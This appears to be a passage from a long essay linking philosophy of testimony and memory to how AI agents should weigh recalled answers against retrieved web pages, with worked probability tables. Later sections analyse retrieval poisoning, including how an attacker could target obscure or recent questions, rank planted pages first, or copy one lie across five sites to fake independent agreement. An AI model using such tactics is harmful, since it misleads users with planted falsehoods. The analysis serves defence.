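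Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons must support. Global reductionists think a hearer needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady made two well-known objections to this in 1992. The first is that checking testimony against other testimony is either circular or endless. If you ask Bill to check what Alice tells you, and Carly to check Bill, you must then check Carly by going back to Alice or finding a fourth person. The second is that nobody has checked enough facts at first hand. Many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, and they could not begin to verify what they believe about history or medicine.

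Elizabeth Fricker added that testimony is too varied to have a single level of reliability. Your friends are probably excellent sources on what music they like and worse ones on politics.

Adler doubts that the circularity is fatal. If past testimony can't count in favour of testimony, then perhaps past perception can't count in favour of perception either, and few people would accept that. He also points out that people test much testimony just by acting on it in everyday life. Someone who follows directions to a petrol station, for example, finds out whether they were right. This answers Coady well for directions and phone numbers, but less well for medieval history, where a false belief may never lead to a practical mistake.

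Coady also argued that people do not reason the way Hume described. When he rang the telephone company, an anonymous voice told him that he owed $165 by 15 June, and he believed it without weighing any probabilities. Reductionists reply that he confuses what someone thinks about at the time with what supports the belief. Coady might well have doubted the voice if it had asked for $165,000.

Local reductionists, including Fricker, ask for less. The hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. You can believe a friend who says he has a new puppy, because whenever he has said so before, you have gone round and seen the dog. No third person comes into it, so the circle never starts. There are three main objections to the local version:

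- **Young children.** A three-year-old has not lived long enough to check whether her parents are reliable, yet surely she can learn from them.
- **The stranger giving directions.** A traveller in a new country asks a passer-by for her hotel and hears that it is three blocks down the road. She seems justified in believing this, although she knows nothing about the passer-by.
- **Poor lie detection.** If having positive reasons depends on skill at spotting bad testimony, people may rarely have them. The research summarised in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) puts ordinary people at about chance level in telling deceptive statements from truthful ones, and police officers do not do significantly better.

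Fricker accepts an exception for children who are still developing, and experiments suggest that young children trust more selectively than Reid supposed. Tim Kenyon argues that the traveller can use the context even if she knows nothing about the speaker. She can probably tell whether the passer-by is a local, for example, and locals rarely gain anything by misdirecting tourists.

The evidence on lie detection is harder to dismiss, although Dan Sperber disputes the conclusion that critics draw from it. But it is a problem for both sides. Anti-reductionists rely on hearers to notice defeaters (reasons to doubt what they are told), and a hearer who can't tell lies from truth will miss many of them. Some anti-reductionists, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, even require hearers to watch for defeaters.

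### The charge of gullibility

The main complaint against anti-reductionism is that it permits too much. Suppose you read a claim by an anonymous blogger on an unfamiliar website. You have no evidence against the blogger, so a simple reading of the anti-reductionist rule allows you to believe the claim. Fricker called such a rule "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

Jennifer Lackey gives a stranger example, in which some aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and describes how hungry tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. You have no reason to doubt the story, because you know nothing about these aliens, including whether they are usually honest or whether the notebook is a diary or a novel. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the story. If she is right, having no reason to doubt a source is not enough to justify believing it, since someone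 who knows nothing about the source will also have no reason to doubt it.

An anti-reductionist can answer that the default was meant only for normal conditions. Adler lists what makes trust reasonable in ordinary conversation: most simple statements are true, lying is usually riskier than honesty, people who mislead others lose their reputations, and hearers automatically filter out absurd claims. Little or none of this is known to hold for the aliens. But this answer concedes ground to reductionists, because a hearer who knows that conditions are normal has the positive reason to trust the speaker that reductionists require.

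Fricker requires hearers to monitor speakers constantly for signs of untrustworthiness. If she means only that hearers would notice such signs if there were any, Adler sees little difference between her view and a modest anti-reductionism. If she means that hearers must make a special effort each time, nobody could meet the requirement for long.

On Lackey's own hybrid view, the speaker must be reliable, and the hearer needs only enough positive reason to make trust not irrational. This makes the traveller's trust easier to justify but still rules out trusting the alien notebook.

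The speaker's half of this view is difficult to turn into a policy. Barnett (2015), in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, imagines that you hear one claim from Sherlock, who is reliable, and another from Clouseau, who is not, but you can't tell which is which. It would be irrational to believe one claim and not the other, so Barnett concludes that your justification can't depend on a difference you can't detect. Even if Lackey can answer this philosophically, an agent can act only on what it can detect. The developer has to secure the speaker's reliability by choosing which databases and websites the agent may search.

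### From philosophy to policy

An agent reading a web page is in much the same position as someone overhearing a conversation, because the page is not addressed to it. Some philosophers hold the assurance view, on which a speaker gives you a special reason to believe her by inviting you to trust her. But suppose Evelyn, whom nobody has invited to trust anything, overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. If she knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems as good as yours.

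Whether AI systems can have justified beliefs at all is also disputed. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, set the question aside and define artificial epistemic agents by what they do, including pursuing knowledge without constant human input. A developer can likewise ask which default produces more true answers and fewer false ones without deciding whether a language model believes anything.

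Under a trust-first policy, an agent checks a statement for reasons to doubt it, such as an old date, signs of satire or a contradiction elsewhere on the page, and uses it if it finds none. Under an evidence-first policy, the agent makes the same check but uses the statement only if it also has a positive reason to believe it, such as the source's good record on similar questions or a calculation that gives the same result.

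A reductionist who has no positive reason to believe a source withholds belief, but an evidence-first agent must still decide what to do next. A developer who wants a more sceptical agent may tell it to rely on its own knowledge, as did the instruction that made GPT-5.5 reject nearly all the false documents in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. This makes memory the default, which neither philosophical position supports. An agent that needs a positive reason to believe a page also needs one to believe the answer it recalls.

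A trust-first agent must instead decide whether a contrary memory counts as a reason to doubt the source. Adler thinks that merely holding a contrary belief is not enough. Suppose you arrive at a party believing that a guest is called Fred, and he introduces himself as Sam. You change your mind at once, because he is in a better position to know. But if someone tells you that it is snowing on Miami Beach, the claim itself gives you a reason to doubt it.

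An agent that remembers Francis as pope should accept a recent news report that names Leo XIV, because popes change and reporters are in a position to know. It should be slower to accept a page that gives a maximum dose of 300 mg when it remembers 20 mg. Both sources disagree with the agent's memory, but in the second case memory also makes the source's claim implausible, which is a reason to doubt it.

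An agent's default matters more when its users also believe by default. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who accept an uncited answer from a language model are probably behaving as anti-reductionists, meaning they believe it because they know of no reason not to. If the agent treated its source the same way, the user can come to believe a false claim without either of them having looked for a positive reason to believe it. Citations don't reliably prevent this. The paper cites an experiment in which even random citations raised users' trust.

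### Recall as testimony from a forgotten speaker

People wrote nearly everything a model learned in training, apart from the growing share that other models wrote. When a model recalls that olanzapine has a maximum dose of 20 mg, it is repeating what unknown authors wrote. An agent that prefers its memory to a retrieved page is therefore often choosing one piece of testimony over another.

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes adversarial prompts that exploit this. One tells the model to choose between "the anonymous texts that trained you" and the person in the conversation. It's fair to call the texts anonymous, but that gives the model no reason to prefer the user, who is only one person and may be just as anonymous. Texts by thousands of authors are better evidence than the word of one user who asks for trust, provided the authors wrote independently and didn't all copy the same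 text.

Philosophers have long asked whether human memory resembles testimony, and Burge relied heavily on the analogy. Memory carries a belief from your past self to your present self, and testimony carries one from another person to you. In his view, you may trust either without first proving that it is reliable.

Barnett uses a detective story to reject the analogy. A detective works out from clues that Professor Plum is the murderer. When he later tells the chief of police, he doesn't go over the clues again, but his belief still rests on them and is only as good as they are. The chief's belief rests on the detective's word, so the chief needs grounds for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole case and finds Plum's name in his old diary. He is now in the same position as the chief, because his only reason for suspecting Plum is the diary entry.

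Barnett holds that a diary is testimony from a former self but ordinary memory is not, because memory normally keeps a belief together with the reasons for it. Suppose you form one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday, you can still remember the bad reasons and drop the second belief. If you had forgotten everything and read only the two conclusions in a diary, you would have no basis for treating them differently.

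By this test, most of a model's recall looks like the diary, because the weights hold the conclusion without its sources. There are exceptions, such as when a model recalls that the square root of 2 is irrational and can also write out the proof. The model may have learned the proof separately, so the proof may not be why it gives that answer, but anyone can check the steps.

People also forget where they learned things, yet they still seem to know them. In *Preserving Preservationism*, Senor (2007) says he believes that Abraham Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theatre but no longer remembers which teacher or book he learned this from. He thinks he is still justified, because he had good evidence when he formed the belief and his memory for important historical facts is reliable. We could trust a model's recall on the same grounds. Researchers can test how reliably a model answers questions of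 a given kind, but they can rarely establish how good the original evidence for a particular answer was.

Forgetting can also remove reasons for doubt. Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, argued against the common view that memory can only preserve justification, not create it. In one of her cases, friends have persuaded a student, Nora, that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, an atheist who is actually very reliable, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. She is caught off guard and believes him. At that point her view of atheists is a defeater, a reason to doubt what Calvin told her, so she doesn't know it. Years later she has lost the prejudice but still remembers what he said, and Lackey thinks she now knows it.

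Senor disagrees, arguing that if forgotten evidence can still support a belief, a forgotten defeater can still undermine it. He replies similarly to another of Lackey's cases, in which Arthur rightly believes his aunt when she tells him that the mayor takes bribes. Arthur never follows the news, so he misses the local media's false denials. Lackey thinks that he doesn't know about the bribes while the denials stand, but does once the cover-up becomes public, although he has learned nothing new. Senor compares Arthur to a man who buys a car without paying the sales tax, and whose purchase is still illegitimate even if the government repeals the tax two months later. The wider debate has moved towards Lackey's side. Wang and Michaelian, in *The Generationist Turn in the Epistemology of Memory*, report that most now think memory can create justification, a view that gradually became dominant.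 Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, also accept that it can, but only under rather demanding conditions.

Nora's forgetting did no harm because she forgot a prejudice, but a model may lose something more valuable. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that language models preserve general patterns of writing and speech more consistently than they preserve the identity of sources, the history of a claim or the reasons to doubt it. Suppose a newspaper prints a false story, hundreds of websites copy it, and the correction appears only once. A model trained on these pages could easily recall the story without the correction.

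Its recalled answer would then pass the anti-reductionist test, because nothing the model remembers counts against it. So "no known reason to doubt" means less for recall than for a retrieved page, which often has a date, an author and a web address that the agent can check for problems. A developer who applies a trust-first policy to both should have the agent search for corrections to what it recalls, at least when the answer matters.

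### What an agent can find out for itself

A strict reductionist holds that trust in testimony must rest on something other than testimony. If retrieved pages and an agent's memory are both testimony, the agent needs some other basis for trusting them. Human reductionists appeal to perception, memory of past checks and inference. An agent has rough equivalents, though these often depend indirectly on other people's testimony.

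Calculation comes closest to being independent of what others have written. An agent can work out the speed implied by the 49-second skating record in *ClashEval* without trusting anyone. But it also needs to know that people can't skate that fast, and it learned that from texts. The calculation makes the claim easier to judge by converting an unfamiliar record time into a speed, which is a more familiar kind of fact.

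Running code is a more direct check. When documentation says that a function returns a sorted list and the model recalls that it doesn't, the agent can call the function and look at the output. This settles the question, at least for that version and input. It is better than choosing between the documentation and the model's memory, since both could be out of date. The result still reaches the agent as text from a tool, and a broken or tampered tool could return a wrong one. An agent can guard against this by first running something whose answer it can work out independently.

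Much the same applies to instruments. A thermometer can't lie, but it can be faulty. Barnett argues that whether you are justified in believing a fuel gauge can depend on your grounds for thinking that it works. An agent that monitors a greenhouse can test a temperature sensor by comparing it with a second one, or by checking whether the reading rises after the agent turns on the heating. If the agent only reads in the manual that the sensor is accurate to half a degree, it is relying on testimony again.

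A developer can also supply experience through training. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program to check a model's answers, then adjust the model's weights to make successful answers more likely. If they gave the model documents of varying quality and rewarded only correct answers, it could learn which kinds of source to rely on. That would resemble Hume's account, in which people learn from experience how often reports match the facts.

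The resemblance has limits. After training, the model may have a good habit but no memory of the checks that produced it. Philosophers who care only about reliability would accept the habit, but those who want the hearer to have the reasons would not. The check must also not depend on testimony itself. Marchal and colleagues note that, for tasks with no automatic check, developers now extend this kind of training by having another model grade the answers against a list of criteria. The trained model is then learning from the grader's opinion, which is a form of testimony.

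The developer can do checks that the agent can't, such as phoning a hospital or visiting a warehouse. Suppose a company compares 200 entries in its stock database with what is on the shelves, finds 196 correct, and tells the agent to trust the database. The company's observations give it a positive reason for this trust, but the agent has only the company's word, like the three-year-old in the objection to local reductionism. Fricker's exception for children seems sensible here too. An agent can reasonably rely on its developer's checks if the developer has made them and the agent can tell a real instruction from text planted in a document.

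### When each default is reasonable

Choosing a default means trading off two kinds of failure. Clark and colleagues, using the philosopher Alvin Goldman's terms, call them error (believing something false) and ignorance (lacking a true belief). A trust-first agent risks more error but less ignorance than an evidence-first agent. The better choice depends on how many of the statements the agent meets are false, how many of those it catches, and how much harm each kind of failure does.

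Suppose an agent reads 1,000 statements on subjects it remembers nothing about. A trust-first agent doubts 5 percent of the true ones. An evidence-first agent accepts 60 percent of the true statements and 5 percent of the false ones. The table compares the two agents in three imaginary environments.

| Environment | Trust-first accepts | Evidence-first accepts | True statements lost per false one avoided |
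|---|---|---|---|
| 2% false, trust-first agent notices 30% of those | 931 true, 14 false | 588 true, 1 false | 26 |
| 30% false, trust-first agent notices 30% of those | 665 true, 210 false | 420 true, 15 false | 1.3 |
| 30% false, trust-first agent notices 90% of those | 665 true, 30 false | 420 true, 15 false | 16 |

In the first environment, the stricter policy is worthwhile only if a false belief does more than 26 times as much harm as a true one does good. In the second, it is worthwhile if the harm is even slightly greater than the good. The third environment has as much dishonesty as the second, but the agent is much better at noticing defeaters, which removes most of the reason to be strict. (Better detection would also help the evidence-first agent a little, which the table leaves out.) The downside of strictness is also smaller than these figures indicate if an agent that lacks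 a reason to believe something can keep looking instead of giving up.

The consequences of choosing the wrong default vary by question. Adler gives the example of a father who readily says that his son's friend Tom is a good kid, but won't say so when someone is investigating drug sales to teenagers. His evidence hasn't changed, but a mistake would now matter more. An agent can reasonably take a film's release date from the first plausible page it finds, yet require a positive reason to trust a drug dose from the same website before repeating it.

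Adler's background conditions help in judging whether a source is honest. They hold quite well for a company's internal records, because the people who write them have to work with the consequences of their mistakes. They also hold for much of a reputable newspaper, which can lose readers or be successfully sued if it prints falsehoods. They hold poorly for an anonymous product review, because the reviewer may gain from lying and has no reputation to lose. Burge's reason for trust has also weakened. An intelligible statement used to be good evidence that a person had something to say, but a program can now produce one for almost nothing.

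Less is known about how well agents notice reasons to doubt a source. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that a Mistral model asked to identify deceptive texts mostly judged whether the statements were plausible and rarely considered whether the writer meant to deceive. A model like that will catch a lie only if it is implausible. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were confident and accurate when given true evidence but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Newer models probably do better, since the GPT-6 models in the study by Basta and colleagues were good at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong, but that study did not test how they judge web pages.

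A trust-first agent is also unlikely to notice when its sources become less reliable. On Burge's account, as Graham explains it, a hearer is entitled to believe testimony because testimony is reliable in normal conditions. A hearer who unknowingly ends up among habitual liars keeps that entitlement, because they have done nothing wrong. That may be the right verdict on a person, but an agent with the same entitlement could still repeat false stock figures for a month. The company that found 196 of 200 database entries correct needs to repeat that check from time to time, because an agent that trusts the database by default has no reason to ask for it.

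## Calculating which answer is more likely to be right

A default is useful when an agent knows almost nothing about a source. But if a developer has even rough estimates of how often the agent's memory and its sources are right, the agent can do better by calculating which of two conflicting answers is more likely to be true.

### A single conflict

Suppose a question has one right answer and m wrong ones. The agent's memory gives the right answer with probability p, and the page it retrieves gives the right answer with probability q. (This p is not the base rate, the share of conflicts in which the source is right.) If either is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the m wrong answers. Suppose also that the two are independent, so the page is right with probability q whether or not memory is right.

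Memory and the page can then disagree in three ways. The table shows the probability of each when memory is right 80 percent of the time, the page is right 90 percent of the time, and there are four possible wrong answers.

| What happens | Probability | Example | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page right, memory wrong | q(1 − p) | 0.180 | 65% |
| Memory right, page wrong | p(1 − q) | 0.080 | 29% |
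| Both wrong, with different answers | (1 − p)(1 − q)(m − 1)/m | 0.015 | 5% |

The last row includes the fraction (m − 1)/m because two wrong answers will match one time in m, leaving no conflict. The three probabilities add up to 0.275, so the agent should expect a conflict on about 27 percent of questions. Dividing each probability by 0.275 gives the last column, which is how likely each case is once the agent knows there is a conflict.

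The page is more likely to be right if q(1 − p) > p(1 − q). Expanding both sides gives q − pq > p − pq, which simplifies to q > p. The agent should therefore trust the page or its memory, whichever is right more often on questions like this one, no matter how many wrong answers are possible.

Before the agent consulted its memory, the page's answer was 90 percent likely to be right. The conflict lowers this to 65 percent, so the agent should still follow the page, but it will be wrong in more than a third of such conflicts.

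### How much poisoning it takes to change the answer

If there is also a chance π that someone has planted a falsehood on the page, the page is right only when nobody has tampered with it and its author got the answer right. Its accuracy then falls from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − π). The agent should switch to its memory once this drops below 0.8, which happens when π exceeds 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11 percent. In general, the break-even rate is 1 − p/q, where p is the accuracy of the agent's memory and q is the accuracy of a page nobody has tampered with.

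| Memory is right | Break-even π if honest pages are 90% accurate | Break-even π if honest pages are 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 44% | 49% |
| 70% | 22% | 29% |
| 80% | 11% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 9% |

An agent with a good memory should stop following retrieved pages if even a small share of them are poisoned, because they can improve its accuracy only slightly. But an agent that recalls the right answer only half the time should keep following pages even if someone has planted a third of them.

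If π is 20 percent, memory is right in 55 percent of conflicts, the page in 35 percent and neither in 10 percent. Even if the agent switches to memory, it is right in only 55 percent of conflicts, compared with 65 percent for its best answer when there was no poisoning.

### When memory and the page agree

The same method applies when memory and the source agree. Both are right with probability pq, which is 0.72 in the example. They give the same wrong answer with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)/m, which is 0.005. An answer they agree on is therefore right 0.72/0.725 of the time, or about 99 percent.

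This holds only if the model's memory and the retrieved page are independent. Suppose the model learned its answer in training from the same page it now retrieves, and its memory is less accurate than the page because it sometimes garbles what it learned. Agreement then shows that the model remembered the page correctly, but gives no further reason to think the page is true. The answer is 90 percent likely to be right, the same as if the agent had no memory of it.

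A shared origin also changes how the agent should weigh a conflict. If its memory is only a garbled copy of the page, the page is still 90 percent likely to be right when the two disagree, instead of 65 percent. But if someone has altered the page since the model was trained, the model may remember a more accurate version.

### Several pages, and pages that copy

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) extended this calculation to any number of sources. Every possible answer starts with a weight of 1. Each independent source that gives an answer multiplies that answer's weight by mA/(1 − A), where A is the source's accuracy. An answer's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all the answers. In the example, memory's answer has a weight of 16, the page's answer has 36, and the three answers that nobody gave have 1 each, so the page's answer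 has a probability of 36/55, the same 65 percent as before.

Suppose instead that the agent finds a mediocre page that is right 70 percent of the time. The page's answer gets a weight of about 9, which makes it 33 percent likely to be right, compared with 56 percent for the remembered answer. If a second mediocre page independently gives the same answer, the weights multiply to about 87, and the pages' answer becomes 82 percent likely to be right. Two independent pages can therefore outweigh a memory that is more reliable than either of them. But if the second page copied the first, the weight stays at about 9 and the agent should keep its own answer.

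Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), imagined two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both report that someone has drawn the number 2 from an urn. If the urn held 100 numbers, the chance that they are both lying is 1 in 2,080. If it held only two numbers, the chance is 1 in 22, because two liars would have to name the same wrong number. So two pages that independently give the same date of birth are much stronger evidence than two that give the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

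Copying is common enough on the web that an agent can't assume its sources are independent. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) describes copying as prevalent in the data that websites serve from databases. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines as examples of misinformation that spread across many sources.

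A small example by Dong and colleagues shows how copying can make a majority vote wrong. Five websites list the employers of five computer scientists. Only one site gets all five right, and two others have copied a fourth, adding some errors of their own. The most common answer is wrong for three of the five people.

Their method detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two accurate sites will share many true answers, but they are unlikely to share the same false ones unless one copied the other. To spot shared mistakes, though, you have to know which answers are false, and to know that you have to discount the copies. The program therefore starts with a guess and revises it. It first put the chance that the two honest sites were copying each other at 87 percent, because they agreed on three people. After it worked out that those three answers were probably true, the chance fell to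 18 percent. With copies discounted, it found four of the five employers, and when it also gave accurate sites more weight, it found all five.

The method needs a table of many answers from each site. An agent that has just retrieved three pages about one question usually has no such table, so the developer would have to detect copying in advance or from the agent's logs. If copying is possible but not certain, the three pages should count as between one and three votes. Dong and colleagues give an example in which three sources agree, any two of them have a 40 percent chance of being linked, and a copier takes 80 percent of its data from the other site. The three sources together are then worth about 2.1 independent votes.

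### Surprising claims

The calculation so far assumes that every answer was equally likely before anyone gave it. Often the agent knows that some answers are more likely than others, as when a page gives a dose of 300 mg for a drug that people normally take in tens of milligrams. Hume gave the most famous rule for such cases in his essay on miracles: no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish".

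Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, thinks Hume meant this as a usable method, not just the truism that you should believe whichever is more likely once you have considered everything. The method is to compare how improbable the event was beforehand with how improbable it is that this kind of witness would be wrong. If a witness is wrong one time in ten, then by this method you should reject their report of any event that had less than a one-in-ten chance of happening.

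Lotteries are a problem for this method. Millican imagines a weekly draw with 1,000 tickets and a newspaper that prints the right number 99 percent of the time. One week it prints 718. The chance that 718 would win was 0.1 percent, and the chance of a misprint is 1 percent, so under Hume's rule you should disbelieve the newspaper. The same comparison holds for every number, so you would disbelieve the newspaper every week, although it is nearly always right.

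The reliability of a report can depend on how improbable the event is. Richard Price, an early critic of Hume, overcorrected when he concluded that it doesn't. Laplace shows this by comparing two draws from an urn, each reported by a witness who lies one time in ten. In the first, the urn holds the numbers 1 to 1,000, and the witness reports number 79. In the second, it holds 999 black balls and one white, and the witness reports white.

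| | "Number 79" | "White" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event beforehand | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of the event and a true report of it | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Chance of a false report of it | 0.01% | 9.99% |
| Chance that the report is true | 90% | 0.9% |

The events are equally rare and the witness is equally honest, but you should believe the report of number 79 and not the report of white. A liar in the numbers game has 999 false numbers to choose from and will rarely pick 79, whereas a liar who has seen a black ball can only say "white". Millican therefore repairs Hume's rule by comparing how likely the event is with how likely a false report of that event is, instead of with how likely false reports are in general.

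A page naming the new pope is like a report of a draw from the numbered urn. Before the conclave of 2025, any given cardinal was unlikely to be elected, but a careless reporter was even less likely to name Robert Prevost, now Leo XIV, by mistake. A report that a celebrity has died today is more like a report of the white ball. Such deaths are rare on any given day, and false reports of them are easier to produce because newspapers write obituaries in advance and hoaxers often invent celebrity deaths. The 300 mg dose is also like the white ball, because one misplaced zero turns 30 into 300.

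An agent can include this in the calculation by multiplying each answer's weight by how probable the answer was beforehand. In the original example, the page's answer had a weight of 36 and memory's had 16. If the page's answer had been only a third as probable as memory's beforehand, its weight would fall to 12, and memory's answer would be more likely to be right even though the page is the more accurate source. But if the page's answer seems implausible only because the agent remembers a different one, lowering its weight would count that memory twice, because the 16 already includes it.

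Laplace also considered a witness with something to gain. If the witness would profit from people believing the number was 79, and so names it in one of every nine lies instead of one in 999, the chance that the report is true falls from 90 percent to 7.5 percent, even though the witness lies just as often. An agent should similarly be more suspicious of a page that recommends a product its publisher sells than of an equally accurate page whose mistakes are random.

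### When both sides are equally reliable

The rule q > p doesn't determine which to trust if memory and the page are equally accurate. Philosophers study a similar situation called peer disagreement, where two people who are equally good at judging a question reach opposite conclusions. On the equal weight view, each should think the other just as likely to be right. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races, and after a close finish you are sure horse A won while your friend is sure horse B did. On this view, you should be 50 percent confident in each.

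The main argument for this view is that favouring yourself would lead to a conclusion that seems absurd. Suppose you were 70 percent confident of being right in every such dispute. After a hundred disputes, you would conclude that you had been right in about 70 of them and were clearly the better judge, without having checked any of the results. An agent could easily make this mistake if it kept notes on the reliability of websites and recorded an error whenever a site contradicted its memory. It would gradually lower its rating of every site that had correct information it lacked.

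Critics object that the equal weight view would make people give up nearly all their convictions on politics or philosophy, where some equally able person always disagrees. Some prefer the right-reasons view, under which whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep their belief. This policy is hard to apply because both people think they judged it correctly.

The equal weight view is also hard to put into numbers. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the "equal weight view"?*, found that the most obvious versions are untenable for anyone who reasons by the rules of probability. For example, if two independent sources are each 80 percent reliable and agree, averaging their opinions gives 80 percent, but the calculation above gives more than 98 percent. If they disagree and there are four possible wrong answers, each source has a 46 percent chance of being right, not 50, because both may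 be wrong.

An agent's memory and a retrieved page are seldom peers in the philosophers' sense, because peers usually have the same evidence and the page may contain news from after the model's cutoff. The useful part of the equal weight view is that an agent should give an answer no extra credit for coming from its own memory.

### People who discount advice

People give their own answers extra weight. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate, and can then revise their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that participants gave advice less weight than their own opinion. Participants also formed opinions of advisers quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain. Yaniv (2005), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, reported that people who knew more about a subject discounted advice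 more heavily, which makes sense if their p is higher. Advice made participants more accurate, but not as much as it could have.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) note that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This weighting would be right if the advisers had all copied one another, but it wastes information if they are independent. One explanation for discounting advice is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, because it can read the reasons on a page but has no record of where its own answer came from.

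Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also had people estimate the calories in various foods after seeing other people's estimates. Some could form their own estimate first, while others couldn't because they weren't told what the food was. The second group gave more accurate answers, apparently because they had no opinion to defend. Models may have a similar weakness, since in Jeripity Venkata's test they were less likely to adopt a document's answer if they had already given their own. Keeping their earlier answers helped in that test because the documents were all false, but it would make models less accurate where most documents are true. A developer could avoid this by having the agent search before it drafts an answer, or by having one copy of the model answer from memory and another compare the results.

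Discounting advice may be more reasonable than laboratory experiments make it look. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants learned their habits in a world where trusting too much can end very badly. In the terms used here, they act as if π were well above zero, even though the experimenter has made sure nobody is trying to deceive them.

These experiments mostly use numerical estimates, which can also be averaged. If one person thinks a dish has 400 calories and another thinks 600, averaging may partly cancel their errors. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* reports that averaging usually beats picking the better estimate. An agent can average two forecasts of next year's inflation, but it should not average two maximum doses for a drug, because if one is correct and the other is a misprint, the average will also be wrong.

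### Where the calculation goes wrong

The calculation depends on accurate values of p, q and π, and an overall average is often the wrong value to use. For example, a model might be right about 95 percent of settled facts but only 20 percent of facts that have changed recently. If a fifth of users' questions are about recent changes, its overall accuracy is 80 percent. If pages are 90 percent accurate on both kinds of question, an agent that applies the rule q > p to the overall averages will follow the page every time. Over 1,000 questions, it would settle 180 conflicts correctly. If it compared p and q separately for each kind of question, it would follow memory on settled facts and the page on recent ones, and would settle 220 correctly.

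So the agent needs to estimate p for this question, which requires some test of what the model reliably recalls, and q and π for this page, which require evidence about where the page came from. Rough estimates are often enough. If memory is right between 20 and 40 percent of the time and the page between 80 and 95, the page is more likely to be right whichever figures you choose. When the ranges overlap, the calculation can't show with any confidence which is more likely to be right, and a third source helps more than a more precise estimate.

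Poisoning is the hardest part to estimate, because an attacker doesn't choose pages at random. If someone has planted falsehoods on one page in 1,000, the average rate is far below the break-even rate of 11 percent, so an agent that uses the average will always follow the page. But the attacker may have targeted ten questions, such as which company's software is safe to install, and made the planted pages come first in the search results for each. For those questions π is close to 100 percent, and the agent will get nearly all of them wrong while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

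An attacker who knows how the agent calculates can also exploit its other assumptions. Questions about obscure or recent subjects make good targets because p is low, so the agent will follow even a fairly suspicious page. Publishing the same lie on five sites makes it look like independent agreement. Copy detection may miss this, since the sites can share only one false answer and be accurate about everything else. The agent would do better to estimate how easily one person could have produced all five pages than to count them.

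## Judging the agent's own recall and deciding when to look things up

An agent needs to know how likely its memory is to be right about a question, both to decide whether to search and to weigh its memory against a page it finds. A developer can estimate this from how well known the subject is, how often such facts change, and how the model behaves when it answers.

### How well known the subject is

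Training text mentions famous subjects thousands of times and obscure ones rarely. This matters most for arbitrary facts, such as dates of birth, which follow no pattern. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has to memorise each one separately.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) measured how models' recall varies with a subject's popularity. They used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions such as who directed a film or wrote a book, and estimated how often the web mentions each subject from monthly views of its Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered 35 percent of all the questions correctly from memory, but only 19 percent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, answered about 15 percent of those 4,000 correctly, so most of the benefit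 of size came from popular subjects.

The researchers then gave GPT-3 the top paragraph from a search of Wikipedia. This corrected 17 percent of its answers and turned another 10 percent from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88 percent of the cases where it helped and 14 percent of those where it did harm. GPT-3 did better when it searched only for subjects with fewer page views than a threshold set for each kind of question. The best system of this type scored 46.5 percent, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike.

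Current models remember far more than GPT-3, so those thresholds are out of date, but obscure facts are still a weakness. Without a document, GPT-5.5 correctly answered only 62 percent of Jeripity Venkata's short factual questions.

Page views measure how famous a subject is, not how well known a particular fact about it is. Millions of people read about Shakespeare, but that doesn't help a model recall what he paid for a particular piece of land. A model can also be right about a subject it has never come across, for example by guessing a person's country from their surname. Popularity also doesn't indicate whether an answer is out of date. In May 2025, three assistants named the wrong pope, even though few people are better known.

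### How often the fact changes

An agent can account for the chance that a remembered answer is out of date by estimating how often answers of that kind usually change. If changes happen at random at an average rate of r per year, and the model's information is t years old, the chance that the answer has not changed is e^(−rt).

Suppose a model with a cutoff in September 2024 gets a question in January 2026, so t is about 1.3. If football coaches keep their jobs for two years on average, r is 0.5 and the chance that a given coach is still in the job is about 52 percent. A model that knew 95 percent of coaches at its cutoff would be right about only half of them. For museum directors, who stay ten years on average, it would be right about 83 percent of the time. The formula doesn't suit posts with fixed terms, so for those the agent should check the calendar.

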